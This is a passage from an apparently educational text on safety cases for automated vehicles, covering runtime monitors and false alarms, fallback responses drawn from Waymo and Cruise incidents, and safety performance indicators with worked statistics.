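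Dario and colleagues combined different kinds of monitor on 2,212 synthetic pictures of runways. The runway detector was wrong on 20.2% of them. The ODD monitor checked the aircraft's position and angles, the out-of-distribution monitor checked four properties of the picture, such as brightness, and the out-of-model-scope monitor compared the detector's internal values with those from earlier correct detections. These percentages follow from the published results:

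| Monitor | Wrong detections rejected | Correct detections rejected | Errors among accepted pictures |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0% | 0% | 20.2% |
| ODD | 23% | 20% | 19.6% |
| Out-of-distribution | 20% | 19% | 19.9% |
| Out-of-model-scope | 20% | 8% | 18.1% |
| All three | 48% | 39% | 17.7% |

Together, the monitors rejected almost half the errors. But they also rejected so many correct detections that the detections in the pictures they accepted were only slightly more reliable than without monitoring. The out-of-model-scope monitor achieved most of that improvement alone, while rejecting far fewer correct detections. Dario and colleagues conclude that the monitors make the system unavailable too often for safety-critical use.

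The experiment used a deliberately simple out-of-distribution monitor and a strict definition of a correct detection, so more sophisticated designs should perform better. The ODD monitor is also meant to keep the aircraft within the conditions that the safety case covers.

Results also vary greatly with the type of disturbance. When the researchers blurred the pictures moderately, as if the camera were out of focus, the out-of-distribution monitor rejected every picture. When they used a moderate blur that imitated frosted glass, it rejected only about 16% of the pictures that caused errors. A good result for one disturbance is therefore weak evidence about another, and even weaker evidence about one that nobody has tested.

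### Why most alarms about rare events are false

Even a much better monitor would produce mostly false alarms if the vehicle rarely leaves its limits. In a hypothetical fleet, one minute in 10,000 is outside the limits. The monitor detects 95% of those minutes and raises a false alarm in 1% of the others. A million minutes of driving would give:

| | Alarm | No alarm | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Outside the limits | 95 | 5 | 100 |
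| Inside the limits | 9,999 | 989,901 | 999,900 |

Only 95 of the 10,094 alarms are real, or fewer than one in a hundred. If 100 shuttles each ran for ten hours a day, their control room would receive about 600 false alarms and six real ones daily. Hodge and colleagues warn that false alarms make operators distrust a monitor, and staff who have checked hundreds of them may well dismiss the next alarm.

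For half of the alarms to be real, the false-alarm rate would have to fall from 1% to about 0.01%. The fleet could try requiring two monitors to agree before raising an alarm. If their errors were independent, both would raise a false alarm in 0.01% of the minutes inside the limits, or about 100 times, and both would detect 90 of the 100 minutes outside. But errors are rarely independent. For example, low sun could confuse two monitors that use the same camera.

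A monitor can also wait for several unusual readings before it raises the alarm. This can reduce false alarms, but a stricter limit on them often means a longer delay. *Latent Dynamics-Aware OOD Monitoring for Trajectory Prediction with Provable Guarantees* (2026) measures this trade-off for a monitor that tracks errors in a car's predictions of how other road users will move, to detect when the pattern of errors changes. The researchers judge the monitor by how long it takes to detect a change and by the average time between false alarms. If the shuttle's monitor waits for five readings half a second apart, the shuttle travels about 11 m between the first and the last.

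The number of false alarms a fleet can tolerate depends on what the vehicle does after each one. Slowing down for a few seconds causes little disruption, so the alarm threshold for it can be low, but stopping in traffic needs stronger evidence because it creates a danger of its own.

### Linking the model's uncertainty to the ODD

A monitor might reduce false alarms by considering operating conditions as well as the model's uncertainty. High uncertainty matters more in fog than on a clear day, when other sensors are more likely to detect what the camera misses. *Enhancing Uncertainty Quantification for Runtime Safety Assurance Using Causal Risk Analysis* (Bouchekir and Guzman Cancimance, 2025) proposes a way to combine uncertainty with conditions, using a self-parking car as its example.

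The analysis starts with a hazard, such as failing to detect a pedestrian, and works back to the events that could cause it. A fault tree, a diagram of how smaller failures combine into a larger one, links the hazard to measurable conditions such as rain, fog, light and speed. Each condition has numerical boundaries. For instance, heavy rain starts at 7.7 mm an hour, and the thickest fog reduces visibility to less than 60 m.

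The researchers then turn the fault tree into a Bayesian network, a model in which the probability of each event depends on the events that lead to it. They add the detector's uncertainty, which they measure with Monte Carlo dropout, and estimates of how well the training data and tests cover the ODD. During operation, the car feeds its current sensor readings into the network, which calculates how much confidence the evidence supports.

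A simplified version for the shuttle could use these invented probabilities that the detector is working adequately:

| | Low model uncertainty | High model uncertainty |
|---|---|---|
| Clear air | 0.99 | 0.90 |
| Fog | 0.95 | 0.60 |

Suppose the model's uncertainty is high and the weather sensor indicates an 80% chance of fog. The result is 0.8 × 0.60 + 0.2 × 0.90, or 0.66. If the team requires at least 0.90, the shuttle has to slow down or stop. In clear air, with the same model uncertainty, the result would be 0.90, so the shuttle could continue.

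The calculation is easy to inspect, and it connects the alarm to the hazard analysis in the safety case. But experts supply the initial probabilities, so the result can be no better than their estimates until operating or simulation data improve them. The method also has the weaknesses of Monte Carlo dropout, and it covers only conditions included in the network. Bouchekir and Guzman Cancimance present a proof of concept and do not report false-alarm rates from real driving.

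Their example also shows why people should review limits that software has derived. The researchers refine the boundaries automatically from simulation records. As printed, one resulting rule excludes speeds above about 44 km/h, while another allows speeds above about 57 km/h in the same light and visibility if the rain is below a set level.

### Evidence about the monitor itself

*Towards an Operational Design Domain That Supports the Safety Argumentation* offers four general strategies for keeping a vehicle inside its ODD, but Loba, Graubohm and colleagues (2025), in *Approaching Safety-Argumentation-by-Design*, consider some exits inevitable in an open world. They outline an argument that an automated lorry causes no unreasonable risk when it leaves its ODD, which excludes heavy snow. It has three parts:

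- The lorry correctly determines each condition, such as the type of road and the amount of snow.
- It correctly concludes from these readings that it has left the ODD.
- This conclusion triggers the manoeuvre that brings the lorry to a safe stop.

The researchers added the last claim after finding that their general template lacked it. Without it, the template would not have required evidence that a lorry's alarm reached the brakes, even if the snow sensor was accurate and the rule was correct.

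Each claim needs measurable requirements. Hodge and colleagues recommend specifying a maximum false-alarm rate at a given detection rate, instead of asking for "a robust OOD detector". The monitor must also run fast enough on the vehicle's own computer. Few of the studies they reviewed report how long a detector takes, and even fewer report the longest time it could take.

The safety case should also show that one fault cannot disable both the driving software and its monitor. This is harder to show if the monitor is part of the same network as the driving software. A separate learned monitor avoids some shared faults but needs its own training data, tests and limits. Christensen and colleagues left such monitors out of their method for defining an ODD because each would need its own ODD. Fixed rules about rain or position are much easier to verify, which is a good reason to use them wherever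 an instrument can measure the limit.

To show with 95% confidence that the monitor detects at least 95% of exits from the operational limits, the shuttle team needs about 60 exits without a miss, by the rule of three. If one minute in 10,000 is outside the limits and each such minute is a separate exit, 60 exits would take about 10,000 hours of driving. The team would therefore have to stage most of them, for example by spraying water, covering a sensor or cutting the data link. The team should also test the monitor, as it does the detector, on kinds of object withheld from the training data.

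Loba and colleagues suggest tracking, after release, how often the lorry fails to detect snowfall. The operator cannot get this figure from the alarm log alone, because a missed snowfall triggers no alarm. Someone has to compare the log with an independent record, such as data from a roadside weather station.

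## What a system does when it leaves its operational limits

An alarm protects people only if the vehicle then does something safe. The vehicle may have to do it with a dirty sensor or no data link, in conditions for which its designers have little evidence. The campus shuttle's possible responses might look like this, with an invented lay-by 60 m ahead:

| Response | What must still work | Time needed |
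|---|---|---|
| Refuse to start | A forecast or a check at the depot | None on the road |
| Take another route | Positioning, a current map and a second road inside the operational design domain (ODD) | Seconds to plan, but before the last junction |
| Slow down | Brakes, and sensors with some remaining range | 1.9 seconds from 20 to 10 km/h |
| Hand over to a person on board | Manual controls and an alert person | Up to about 35 seconds for steady steering |
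| Ask remote staff | Cameras, a data link and a free member of staff | Seconds to connect, often minutes to resolve |
| Stop in the lane | Brakes | 3.3 seconds |
| Pull into the lay-by | Brakes, steering, sensors and positioning | About 22 seconds at 10 km/h |

### Cancelling, rerouting and slowing

Cancelling a trip is the easiest response to defend, because a vehicle in its depot endangers nobody. Waymo agreed to suspend its San Francisco service on 23 November 2026, ahead of heavy rain and unusually high tides (St. Clair, 2026, *SF mayor says Waymo agrees to pause service Monday ahead of storm*). But this response depends on a forecast. On 20 May 2026, streets in Atlanta flooded before the National Weather Service had issued any alert. The Next Web reported that Waymo's weather monitoring relies partly on official alerts, so it had no signal to act on. A developer needs to know how often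 dangerous weather arrives without warning, and needs another response for vehicles already on the road.

Those vehicles may be able to take a different road if they learn of the hazard before the last junction, but in a storm the other roads may flood too. During San Francisco's floods on 18 November 2026, one passenger spent an hour and a half in a Waymo that pulled over about ten times at flooded streets, according to Slashdot's *Several Waymo Self-Driving Cars Stalled in Traffic as San Francisco's Streets Flooded* (2026). The campus shuttle cannot reroute because its ODD is a single loop.

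Slowing down takes effect sooner than other responses. It gives the sensors more time to detect hazards and makes any collision less severe, so it helps in fog or when a camera is dirty. It helps much less with dangers that do not depend on speed, such as deep water, where a car can float away even if it enters slowly.

### Handing over and asking for help

A person who takes over needs time to understand the situation. Thieme, Ramos and colleagues (2023), in *Proceedings of the 3rd International Workshop on Autonomous Systems Safety*, discuss a fatal 2018 crash in Tempe, Arizona. An automated test car detected a pedestrian 5.6 seconds before hitting her, but did not predict her path correctly or slow down. Its designers relied on the operator to intervene, but the operator was looking at a phone. Someone watching the road could have braked in that time, but someone who first had to look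 up and work out what was happening might not have.

Handing control to a person is harder when that person is remote. Thieme and colleagues point out that people who control a ship from shore may miss what they would have sensed on board. A safety case that relies on a handover should therefore include takeover times from realistic trials, where nothing happens for an hour before the alarm. It must also show that the vehicle stays safe until the person has control.

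Driverless taxis have no operator on board, so they ask remote staff for help. Staff can usually confirm quickly that a car's plan is sensible, but moving a stuck car takes longer. A passenger in the Atlanta floods told the newspaper AJC (2026) that an agent had to reverse the car out of the water. A notification gave an estimated wait of 54 minutes for roadside help, although another car with a human driver collected the passenger after about 20. In San Francisco in November, three specialists needed half an hour to move one car into the right-hand lane, according to a San Francisco Chronicle account quoted by Slashdot. Such delays make remote help a poor response to rising water, though it is reasonable when a car is confused by a junction.

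### Why stopping is not always safe

If nothing else works, the vehicle should reach a minimal risk condition. The term comes from SAE J3016, which defines levels of driving automation, and means a stable, stopped state that reduces the risk of a crash. Koopman (2024), in *Anatomy of a Robotaxi Crash*, points out that the risk need not be minimal, despite the name, and that SAE J3016 explicitly does not cover safety. A developer who shows that a vehicle always reaches this condition has shown that it stops, but not that it is safe to stop there.

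How a system should respond depends partly on where it is. In September 2022, a robotaxi stopped on tram tracks in San Francisco and held up a tram carrying 140 passengers for seven minutes, until an employee arrived and moved the car. Thieme and colleagues conclude that simply stopping is not always the safest response to a failure, and suggest that a robotaxi should first try to reach a parking space.

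The right response also depends on the traffic and on what has just happened. If the shuttle loses its data link on the fire engines' route, it should carry on to the lay-by. If smoke fills the cabin, it should stop at once and open the doors. If it has just hit something it cannot identify, it should stay where it is, because a person may be under the wheels and moving could injure them further.

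Staying stopped can be difficult too. Waymo recalled all 4,488 of its cars in November 2026, partly because they did not stay stopped for police hand signals (Rivers, 2026, *Waymo Issues Two Important Safety Recalls On The Same Day*). An earlier fault let cars that had stopped for a school bus drive on while its red lights were still flashing. Waymo's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E084* (2025) connects that fault with features meant to keep its cars from blocking priority vehicles, such as fire engines.

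### The San Antonio flood

On 20 April 2026 an empty Waymo in San Antonio, Texas, came to a flooded section of a road with a 40 mph speed limit. According to Waymo's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E026* (2026), the car detected water that might be too deep to cross, slowed down and drove on. The flood washed it into Salado Creek. Nobody was hurt. Navarro and Clayton (2026) report in *Waymo recalls almost 3,800 robotaxis after flooding incident in San Antonio* that another empty Waymo had become stranded in floodwater in the city earlier that month.

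The car had recognised the danger, so a better water detector alone would not have saved it. The fault lay in the step between detecting the danger and responding to it, which Loba and colleagues found missing from their own safety-case template. Waymo described the defect similarly, saying that on faster roads its cars might slow but not stop when they detected a lane that might be impassable.

Waymo's report gives no cause. One possible reason for such a design is that stopping on a fast road is itself dangerous, because the next driver may not expect it. Let p be the probability that the water is too deep, S the expected harm from stopping, and F the expected harm from driving into deep water. The car should stop if

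p > S ÷ F.

If driving into deep water would be 100 times as harmful as stopping, the car should stop whenever the chance of deep water is above 1%. A safety case does not need exact values, but it should state roughly what threshold the vehicle uses and why. It should also consider whether the car could turn round, which may be better than stopping or driving on.

Waymo restricted its service on the day of the accident, using weather-related controls and changes to the cars' maps to exclude more of the conditions in which a car might meet a flooded, higher-speed road. Four days later, its safety board decided to recall 3,791 vehicles with fifth- and sixth-generation driving systems. All of them had already received the interim restrictions.

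These restrictions made a car less likely to reach deep water but did not correct what it would do there. In its letter of 11 May, *ADS Software May Allow Vehicle to Drive onto a Flooded Roadway* (2026), NHTSA noted that the remedy was still under development and required Waymo to describe it in an amended report. Waymo appears not to have published a permanent remedy since.

The restrictions failed their first well-documented test within a month. During the Atlanta storm of 20 May, an empty Waymo drove onto a flooded road and got stuck, according to TTNews' *Waymo Halts Robotaxi Service in 5 Cities Over Flood Risk*. Waymo told reporters that the car had "encountered a flooded road and stopped" (Quartz, 2026), which is compatible with the TTNews account if the car stopped in the water. Waymo suspended service in Atlanta, Austin, Dallas and Houston, having already paused it in San Antonio,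 and resumed it in Atlanta after a week. Waymo said only one car in Atlanta had needed recovery and "a handful" of others had been delayed (AJC, 2026).

In a safety case, an interim limit on the ODD is a claim that needs evidence. Waymo could apply the limit to the whole fleet in a day instead of waiting for new software, but the limit worked only if the company could predict where the water would be.

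### San Francisco's floods in November 2026

Six months later, some of Waymo's cars had the opposite problem. On 18 November 2026, water spouted from manholes and flooded two lanes of Oak Street in San Francisco. *Waymo Blocks Traffic on Flooded Oak Street* (Barmann, 2026) reports that a Waymo stopped in front of the water and blocked one of the few passable lanes. The Chronicle reported that other drivers had to swerve into deeper water to get round it.

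The car on Oak Street stayed out of the floodwater but shifted some of the risk to other people. A test that checked only whether the car entered deep water would have counted this as a success. A safety case needs to report both errors, entering water that is too deep and refusing to enter water that is shallow enough. It should also count the harm to the drivers behind the car.

Waymo had tracked the storm and reduced its fleet before suspending service at about 11 a.m., according to The Machine Record's *Waymo suspended its Bay Area robotaxi service on Nov. 18, 2026* (2026). The smaller fleet probably limited the disruption, but cars were already blocking streets when Waymo suspended service.

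### The Cruise collision

Robotaxis that stop in traffic annoy other drivers, so developers have good reason to make them pull over. On 2 October 2023, a robotaxi run by Cruise, a subsidiary of General Motors, showed how badly that can go after a collision. A pedestrian was crossing a San Francisco street against the signal when a human driver in a Nissan hit her and threw her into the robotaxi's path. Koopman reconstructed the events from two investigation reports that Cruise had commissioned:

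| Seconds from the robotaxi's impact | Event |
|---|---|
| −4.7 | The pedestrian stops in the next lane because oncoming traffic blocks her way. |
| −2.9 | The Nissan hits her at 21.7 mph. |
| −0.78 | She enters the robotaxi's lane, about 21.5 feet ahead of it. |
| 0 | The robotaxi hits her at 18.6 mph, then runs over her. |
| 1.78 | The robotaxi stops. |
| 1.83 | It begins to pull over, dragging her underneath. |
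| Within 5 | Remote staff connect, and can see and hear what is happening. |
| 5.8 | The car's software detects wheel slip and begins a gradual stop. |
| 8.8 | The car comes to rest, about 20 feet further on. |

The car could have avoided the first impact by braking as soon as the pedestrian entered its lane. But the most important interval for a fallback response is the twentieth of a second between stopping and moving again, which was too short for any person to intervene. The remote staff connected quickly by human standards, but by then the car was already partway through the manoeuvre.

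The engineering consultancy Exponent found that the car decided to move because its software misidentified where the woman was, which part of the car had hit her and where the car itself was, according to Fox Business' *Analysis reveals how GM's Cruise robotaxi struck and dragged pedestrian 20 feet*. The point of impact mattered because the software chose between pulling over and staying still based on the type of collision, according to Cruise's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 23E-086* (2023). It classified this one as a side impact and chose to pull over.

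Exponent identified no hardware or software failure. The components worked as their makers intended, so this was the kind of hazard that ISO 21448 covers. A side-facing camera had the pedestrian's feet and lower legs in view throughout, but the software never recognised them as belonging to a person. Koopman adds that the car might have dragged her up to 100 feet if her body had not made a wheel slip. The software detected that the car's ability to move was impaired, but not why.

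Cruise employees called it unrealistic to expect the car to track a pedestrian through such a collision. The sequence was indeed rare, and the Nissan's driver, who fled, had caused it. Koopman replies that a robotaxi will inevitably encounter accidents that other people start, and has to respond to them reasonably. He recommends that a car not move after a collision until the position of every nearby pedestrian and cyclist is known, including anyone who might be underneath. A short wait for remote staff would usually be worthwhile, even if it holds up traffic.

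A rough calculation with invented figures supports him. Suppose that waiting in the lane for one minute creates a 1 in 10,000 chance of a second serious crash, and that after a car hits something it cannot identify, there is a 1 in 100 chance that a person is trapped under the car. If the two outcomes are about equally harmful, moving at once is 100 times as dangerous as waiting. The chance that someone is trapped would have to be very small to justify moving without a check.

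The emergency continued after the car came to rest. Koopman found no sign that Cruise or its contractors called the emergency services; a bystander did. About eight minutes after the collision, rescuers at the scene had to ask the remote staff to keep the car still. The safety case should therefore cover who calls for help, who can immobilise the vehicle and how rescuers reach someone with authority over it.

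Cruise recalled the software in 950 vehicles and said that with its update, the car would have stayed still. California's Department of Motor Vehicles had already suspended Cruise's driverless permits on 24 October, before the recall. According to Cruise, one reason was the department's finding that the company had not disclosed the dragging at a meeting the morning after the collision. The federal regulator, NHTSA, closed its own investigation in January 2025, citing the recall and the fact that Cruise had gone out of business (*ODI Resume*, 2025). As a result, there is little evidence from the road about how well the new response works.

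### When many vehicles stop at once

San Francisco's emergency services reported at least 55 incidents in which robotaxis interfered with their work, and the fire department later put its own count at 74. Koopman and Widen note that nobody has definitively shown that any of these incidents harmed anyone. But each delay created a risk, and robotaxis took up time that crews needed for the emergency.

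One stopped car is usually a local problem, but vehicles that share software, a phone network or a control room can all stop for the same reason. In June 2022, more than half a dozen robotaxis blocked a San Francisco street for a couple of hours, until employees moved them. In the August 2023 stranding, the shared cause was apparently an overloaded phone network. Koopman and Widen asked what would happen if an earthquake cut communications or the power to traffic lights.

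On 20 December 2025, a substation fire cut power to nearly a third of San Francisco. Waymo designs its cars to treat a dark traffic light as a four-way stop, where drivers take turns. The cars crossed more than 7,000 dark junctions that day, according to Insurance Journal's *Waymo’s San Francisco Outage Raises Doubts Over Robotaxi Readiness During Crises* (2025). But sometimes a car sent remote staff a request to confirm that it could proceed, and waited for the reply.

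Waymo (2026) reported in a filing to California's public utilities regulator that lights had started to fail by noon. At about 5 p.m. requests rose well above their usual volume, and replies slowed. Some cars waited at junctions and added to the congestion. Waymo suspended the service at about 5.55 p.m. and told its cars to park so it could return them to their depots in waves, as Smart Cities Dive reported.

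Between noon and 11 p.m., 829 Waymo vehicles drove in the affected area and made 1,593 stops of at least two minutes. One car could make several stops, and the total includes stops in ordinary traffic jams, so some accounts were wrong to report more than 1,500 stalled robotaxis. More than 96% of the stops ended when the car drove on by itself.

The remaining stops were more disruptive. Staff or emergency crews had to retrieve cars by hand at least 63 times, according to an account of a March 2026 public hearing by SFCTA, the city's transport authority. At least three cars directly hindered the emergency services, delaying an ambulance by 40 minutes and blocking firefighters on the way to two fires, including the one that had caused the power cut. City officials also complained that Waymo was slow to respond to them, taking almost an hour in one case.

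A small calculation shows how a remote-assistance service can fail suddenly. A hypothetical fleet has 100 cars and five remote staff, who each take one minute to handle a request. On a normal day, each car drives for an hour between requests, so the staff receive fewer than two requests a minute and usually answer at once.

In a power cut, each car needs help from staff after every five minutes of driving. The staff can still handle only five requests a minute, so it takes 20 minutes to serve all 100 cars once. In each 20-minute cycle, a car drives for five minutes, waits for 14 and gets help for one, so about 70 cars are waiting at any moment. The fleet would need at least 17 staff to prevent this queue. Tests on ordinary days, when staff answer within seconds, would not reveal the problem.

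Employing that many people for a rare emergency would be expensive, so it makes sense to reduce the number of requests as well. If each of the 100 cars could drive for 50 minutes between requests, five staff would be enough again. Waymo can now mark an area as having a power cut, which gives its cars more context and lets them send fewer requests. It has also added an alert for sudden increases in requests about dark traffic lights, so that managers can act sooner.

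Koopman told Fortune (2025) that the problem appeared to be an "operational management failure", not a software failure in the cars. That seems right, since each car did roughly what its designers intended. So even good evidence about a single car cannot support a claim about the fleet. The developer also has to show how many cars a common failure could stop, how quickly staff could suspend the service, and whether the cars could clear the road without a data link. At the hearing in March, Waymo declined to say how many remote staff it had for each vehicle or how long its disabled cars had obstructed traffic.

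## How operating data test the safety case after release

An alert for surges in requests to remote staff, like Waymo's, can also test the safety case if the developer ties it to a claim. For example, the case might include the claim that remote staff answer before a waiting car blocks a junction. A long queue of requests suggests that this claim is false, and someone has to decide whether the fleet can keep driving.

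UL 4600 requires developers to set up tests like this, which it calls safety performance indicators (SPIs). An SPI is a measurement with a threshold, tied to a claim in the safety case. According to Wagner and Carlan, developers generally collect ordinary evidence before an assessment to support a claim, but use SPIs to detect situations in which the claim might be false. SPIs therefore partly counter confirmation bias, because the team has to write down what would count against its own argument.

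### From a claim to an indicator

Robotaxis have dragged downed power lines and emergency tape along a street, and one drove through a construction zone and got stuck in wet concrete, as Koopman and Widen report. Suppose a developer claims that its fleet enters closed lanes at most once per 10 million miles. The obvious measurement is the number of entries per mile. The team has to define an entry precisely, for example by deciding whether it counts if the wind has knocked the cones over. It then sets a threshold, finds a source of data and names the person who must act. With invented figures, the indicators for this claim might be:

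| Type | Measurement | Threshold | Response |
|---|---|---|---|
| Harm | Injuries in a closed lane | 1 | The safety director suspends service near roadworks the same day. |
| Breach of the claim | Entries into closed lanes | 3 in 5 million miles | The safety board decides on restrictions within 24 hours. |
| Near miss | The car stays out of the lane but brakes late | 3 in 500,000 miles | The detection team looks for the cause within a week. |
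| Broken assumption | Closures that the city reports only after work has begun | 5% of closures in a month | The operations manager stops relying on the city's notices. |
| First-time surprise | Kinds of barrier missing from the training data and tests | 2 new kinds in a month | Safety engineers review the list of test scenarios. |

In UL 4600, a lagging indicator records harm or incidents that have already happened, and a leading indicator gives a warning beforehand. Wagner and Carlan count near misses as lagging, but a near miss such as a late stop can still warn the team before a car enters a closed lane. Ratiu, Rohlinger and colleagues (2024) report in *Towards an Argument Pattern for the Use of Safety Performance Indicators* that lagging indicators alone do not satisfy the standard.

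Early indicators give faster results because the events they count are more common. If the cars should brake late at most once per million miles, three late stops in 500,000 miles are as surprising as three entries in 5 million miles, so the team learns of the problem after a tenth of the distance. But late stops are a useful warning only if they tend to precede entries, so UL 4600 recommends comparing the predictions from leading indicators with the later record of harm.

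An indicator can also be simple. If the campus shuttle had counted vehicles parked along the loop, with a threshold of one, the count would have alerted the team to its false assumption about the roadside when the contractor's first van parked there.

Ratiu and colleagues, some of whom work for companies in the Volkswagen group, describe three responses to a breach. The operator can restrict the service, for example by lowering speeds, excluding an area or grounding the fleet. Engineers can correct the system. The safety team can revise the safety case and its indicators if the breach exposed a hazard they had missed.

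The time available to investigate an event before the next one depends on the size of the fleet. If cars enter closed lanes once per 2 million miles and the fleet drives 5 million miles a month, the next entry will come after about 12 days on average. A fleet ten times as large would have one about every 29 hours, and a month-long investigation would be far too slow unless the operator restricted the service first.

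### What three entries would show, and what none would

If the true rate is exactly one entry per 10 million miles, the team should expect 0.5 entries in 5 million miles. Assuming that entries occur independently, the probability of exactly k entries is

e^(−0.5) × 0.5^k ÷ k!

This gives probabilities of 60.7% for no entries, 30.3% for one, 7.6% for two and about 1.4% for three or more. Three entries are therefore strong evidence against the claim, though 1.4% is the chance of seeing three or more entries if the claim is true, not the chance that the claim is true.

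The choice of threshold is a compromise. The table compares a fleet that only just meets the claim with one whose rate is five times too high:

| Entries in 5 million miles that trigger a response | Chance of an alarm at the claimed limit | Chance of an alarm at five times the limit |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 39% | 92% |
| 2 | 9% | 71% |
| 3 | 1.4% | 46% |

With a threshold of three, the team would miss a fleet five times as dangerous as the limit allows more than half the time. The team could reasonably investigate the first entry, restrict the service after the second, and withdraw the claim after the third. It also has to allow for repeated checks, because even with the threshold of three, a fleet exactly at the limit has a 25% chance of at least one false alarm over 20 separate periods of 5 million miles.

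Five million miles without an entry would be weak evidence that a fleet meets the claimed limit. A fleet exactly at the limit would have a 61% chance of such a record, and a fleet with twice that rate would still have a 37% chance. By the rule of three, the developer needs about 30 million miles without an entry to support the claim with 95% confidence. After 5 million, it can claim only that entries occur no more than about once per 1.7 million miles.

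An indicator that stays below its threshold therefore does not confirm the claim. Ratiu and colleagues make the same point about SPIs generally, noting that a claim may be false even when none of its indicators has breached its threshold.

### Connecting the argument to live data

A large safety case may have hundreds of claims, and a breach of one can affect many others. Denney, Habli and Pai (2015), in *Dynamic Safety Cases for Through-Life Safety Assurance*, proposed a safety case that developers update continuously from operating data. Habli, in *Dynamic Reasoning for Safety Assurance*, describes it as a cycle of four activities:

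- Identify the doubtful points in the argument, and the variables that would reveal a problem with each.
- Monitor those variables during operation.
- Analyse the data to update confidence in each claim and in the claims that depend on it.
- Respond by changing the system, the argument or both.

The developer writes some responses in advance as rules. In one of Habli's examples, a rule removes a branch of the argument if traffic becomes denser than was assumed in that branch. In another, a rule creates an urgent task for an engineer to inspect the evidence when confidence in a claim falls below a set level. For the robotaxis, the first kind of rule could remove the argument that relies on the city's closure notices as soon as too many notices arrive late. Software can apply such a rule within seconds, but an engineer still has to judge whether the remaining argument is good enough.

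Denney and Pai (2024), in *Reconciling Safety Measurement and Dynamic Assurance*, add a calculation of how much risk has changed. They address "practical drift", in which operators gradually relax safety measures to improve performance and nothing bad happens for a while. Their hypothetical example is an aircraft that uses a camera system to follow the runway's centre line. If the system malfunctions, another safety measure should disengage it.

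In 32 tests before release, this measure worked 24 times, or 75%. The operator then allows a larger deviation before disengagement, to get aircraft off the runway sooner. In the next ten operations, the measure fails four times by its original definition. Adding these ten operations to the test results gives 30 successes in 42, or 71%. The four failures also show that the underlying problem is more common than the developers thought. Together, the changes raise the estimated chance that the aircraft will leave the side of the runway from 1.6 to 2.4 in 100,000, or by about 49%.

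The risk stays in the same broad category, so a manager looking only at categories would see no change. When the operator also delays emergency braking, the estimate reaches 24 in 100,000, 15 times the original figure and above the approved level. The estimate changes even though no aircraft has left the runway. Denney and Pai have built a preliminary version of the measurement system into NASA's safety-case software, which colours each indicator green or red. Their numbers only illustrate the method, and the prototype does not yet account for the uncertainty in each estimate when calculating the final risk.

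### A detector for construction cones

The runway example also shows a weakness of simply adding new results to old ones. Four failures in ten is a poor result, but it barely changed the estimate because the earlier tests outnumbered the new operations.

*A Subjective Logic-based method for runtime confidence updates in safety arguments* (Herd and Heinemann, 2026) uses the example of a system that detects construction cones. In tests before release, the detector found 2,334 cones and missed 106, a success rate of 95.7%. If it then missed 40 of the next 100 cones, perhaps because a contractor had started using a different design, the combined success rate would fall only to 94.3%.

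Their method instead divides the opinion about each claim into belief, disbelief and uncertainty, which add up to 1. With r successes and s failures, these are:

- belief = r ÷ (r + s + 2)
- disbelief = s ÷ (r + s + 2)
- uncertainty = 2 ÷ (r + s + 2)

The test results give 0.956, 0.043 and 0.001. The researchers then add some uncertainty by hand because the test pictures may not represent real roads. During operation, a safety performance indicator (SPI) checks each camera frame and records a violation if the detector missed too large a share of the nearby cones. The software groups the frames into separate windows. Windows without violations gradually increase belief in the claim, while violations immediately shift belief to disbelief.

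Herd and Heinemann demonstrated the method in a driving simulator, where they tracked confidence in the claim as the simulated car passed construction sites. The quick penalty is sensible for a safety alarm, but it means that the resulting number is no longer an ordinary probability that the claim is true. The method also assumes that the windows are independent, although two windows from the same construction site at sunset would probably have the same errors.

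A bigger obstacle on real roads is that calculating the SPI requires knowing which cones the detector missed. The simulator supplies their positions, but a car would need another sensor, a later review of its recordings or a report from someone at the site.

Bouchekir and Guzman Cancimance provide a second recent implementation, the Open-DSC software for their self-parking car. It uses current conditions, whereas Herd and Heinemann's method depends on a growing record of successes and failures. A developer could use Open-DSC to help determine whether a car should continue its trip, and Herd and Heinemann's method to help engineers decide whether the safety argument is still sound.

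Neither is evidence that dynamic safety cases prevent accidents. In *Towards Dynamic Safety Cases for Cobots*, Buysse, Tloul and colleagues (2025) apply the idea to robots that work alongside people and say that practical applications remain scarce. In *Confidence in dynamic assurance cases*, Diemert (2026) also finds that little is known about whether practitioners use the existing methods for measuring confidence. He proposes replacing precise figures with phrases such as "very high belief", which software can still combine by fixed rules. *A Structured Approach to Safety Case Construction for AI Systems* (2026) adds that when AI systems change quickly, live data may arrive faster than anyone can check it and revise the argument.

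### Events that nobody records

A car that does not recognise a closed lane may not log the error, just as a lorry may not log a snowfall it fails to detect. If the developer detects only half of all entries into closed lanes, three logged entries probably mean that about six occurred. The distance the cars must drive without a detected entry to support the claim also doubles, from 30 to 60 million miles.

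Independent reports can reveal incidents that a developer's own log misses. The San Francisco fire department, for example, kept its own count of incidents with robotaxis, which did not depend on what the cars had detected. A developer can also compare its log with an independent list to estimate how many incidents are missing from both. Suppose the log records 20 times when a car entered a closed lane, the city's road crews report 15, and 10 appear on both lists. The log contains two-thirds of the incidents that the crews reported. If it also contains two-thirds of all such incidents, the total is 30. The two lists together cover 25, so about five remain unrecorded. This method works only if the lists are independent. In practice, both will include obvious incidents, such as a car stuck in wet concrete, and miss brief ones at night, so the estimate is likely to be too low.

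Some errors are hard to count even with complete recordings. *The Impact of Operational-Data Fidelity when Assessing Safety-Critical Autonomous-Vehicle Software* (Salako and Muhammad, 2026) considers a monitor that either allows the car's planned movement or intervenes. If the monitor brakes and nobody is hurt, the braking may still have been unnecessary. To judge whether it was, engineers have to reconstruct what would have happened without it, which requires a model of how other road users would have behaved.

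The log must also record the type of each failure. In Salako and Muhammad's invented example, the monitor makes 50,000 decisions, including two needless interventions and two missed dangers. The overall failure rate is 0.008%, but if only 100 of the decisions involved real danger, the monitor missed 2% of the dangers. Assessors could not see this from a log that recorded only "four failures". Salako and Muhammad show that such data can lead to dangerously optimistic conclusions even when assessors try to use them cautiously.

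### Changes in routes and software

A fleet's record can improve because its routes have become easier. Suppose the robotaxis meet one closed lane per 10,000 miles in the city centre and one per 50,000 miles in the suburbs. If the company moves all its cars from the city centre to the suburbs, the number of times they enter a closed lane per mile should fall by 80%, even though the software is no better at recognising closures. The team should therefore also report entries per closure encountered, and separate the results by road type, time of day and weather.

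New software is a harder problem. UL 4600 requires developers to record which version of the system produced each piece of SPI data. If the fleet drives 5 million miles a month and receives a major update every month, no single version will reach 30 million miles. Discarding all earlier data after each update would be too strict, since a change to the door controls should not affect how cars recognise cones, but keeping all of it would be too lenient, since retraining the detector could affect how they recognise every kind of object.

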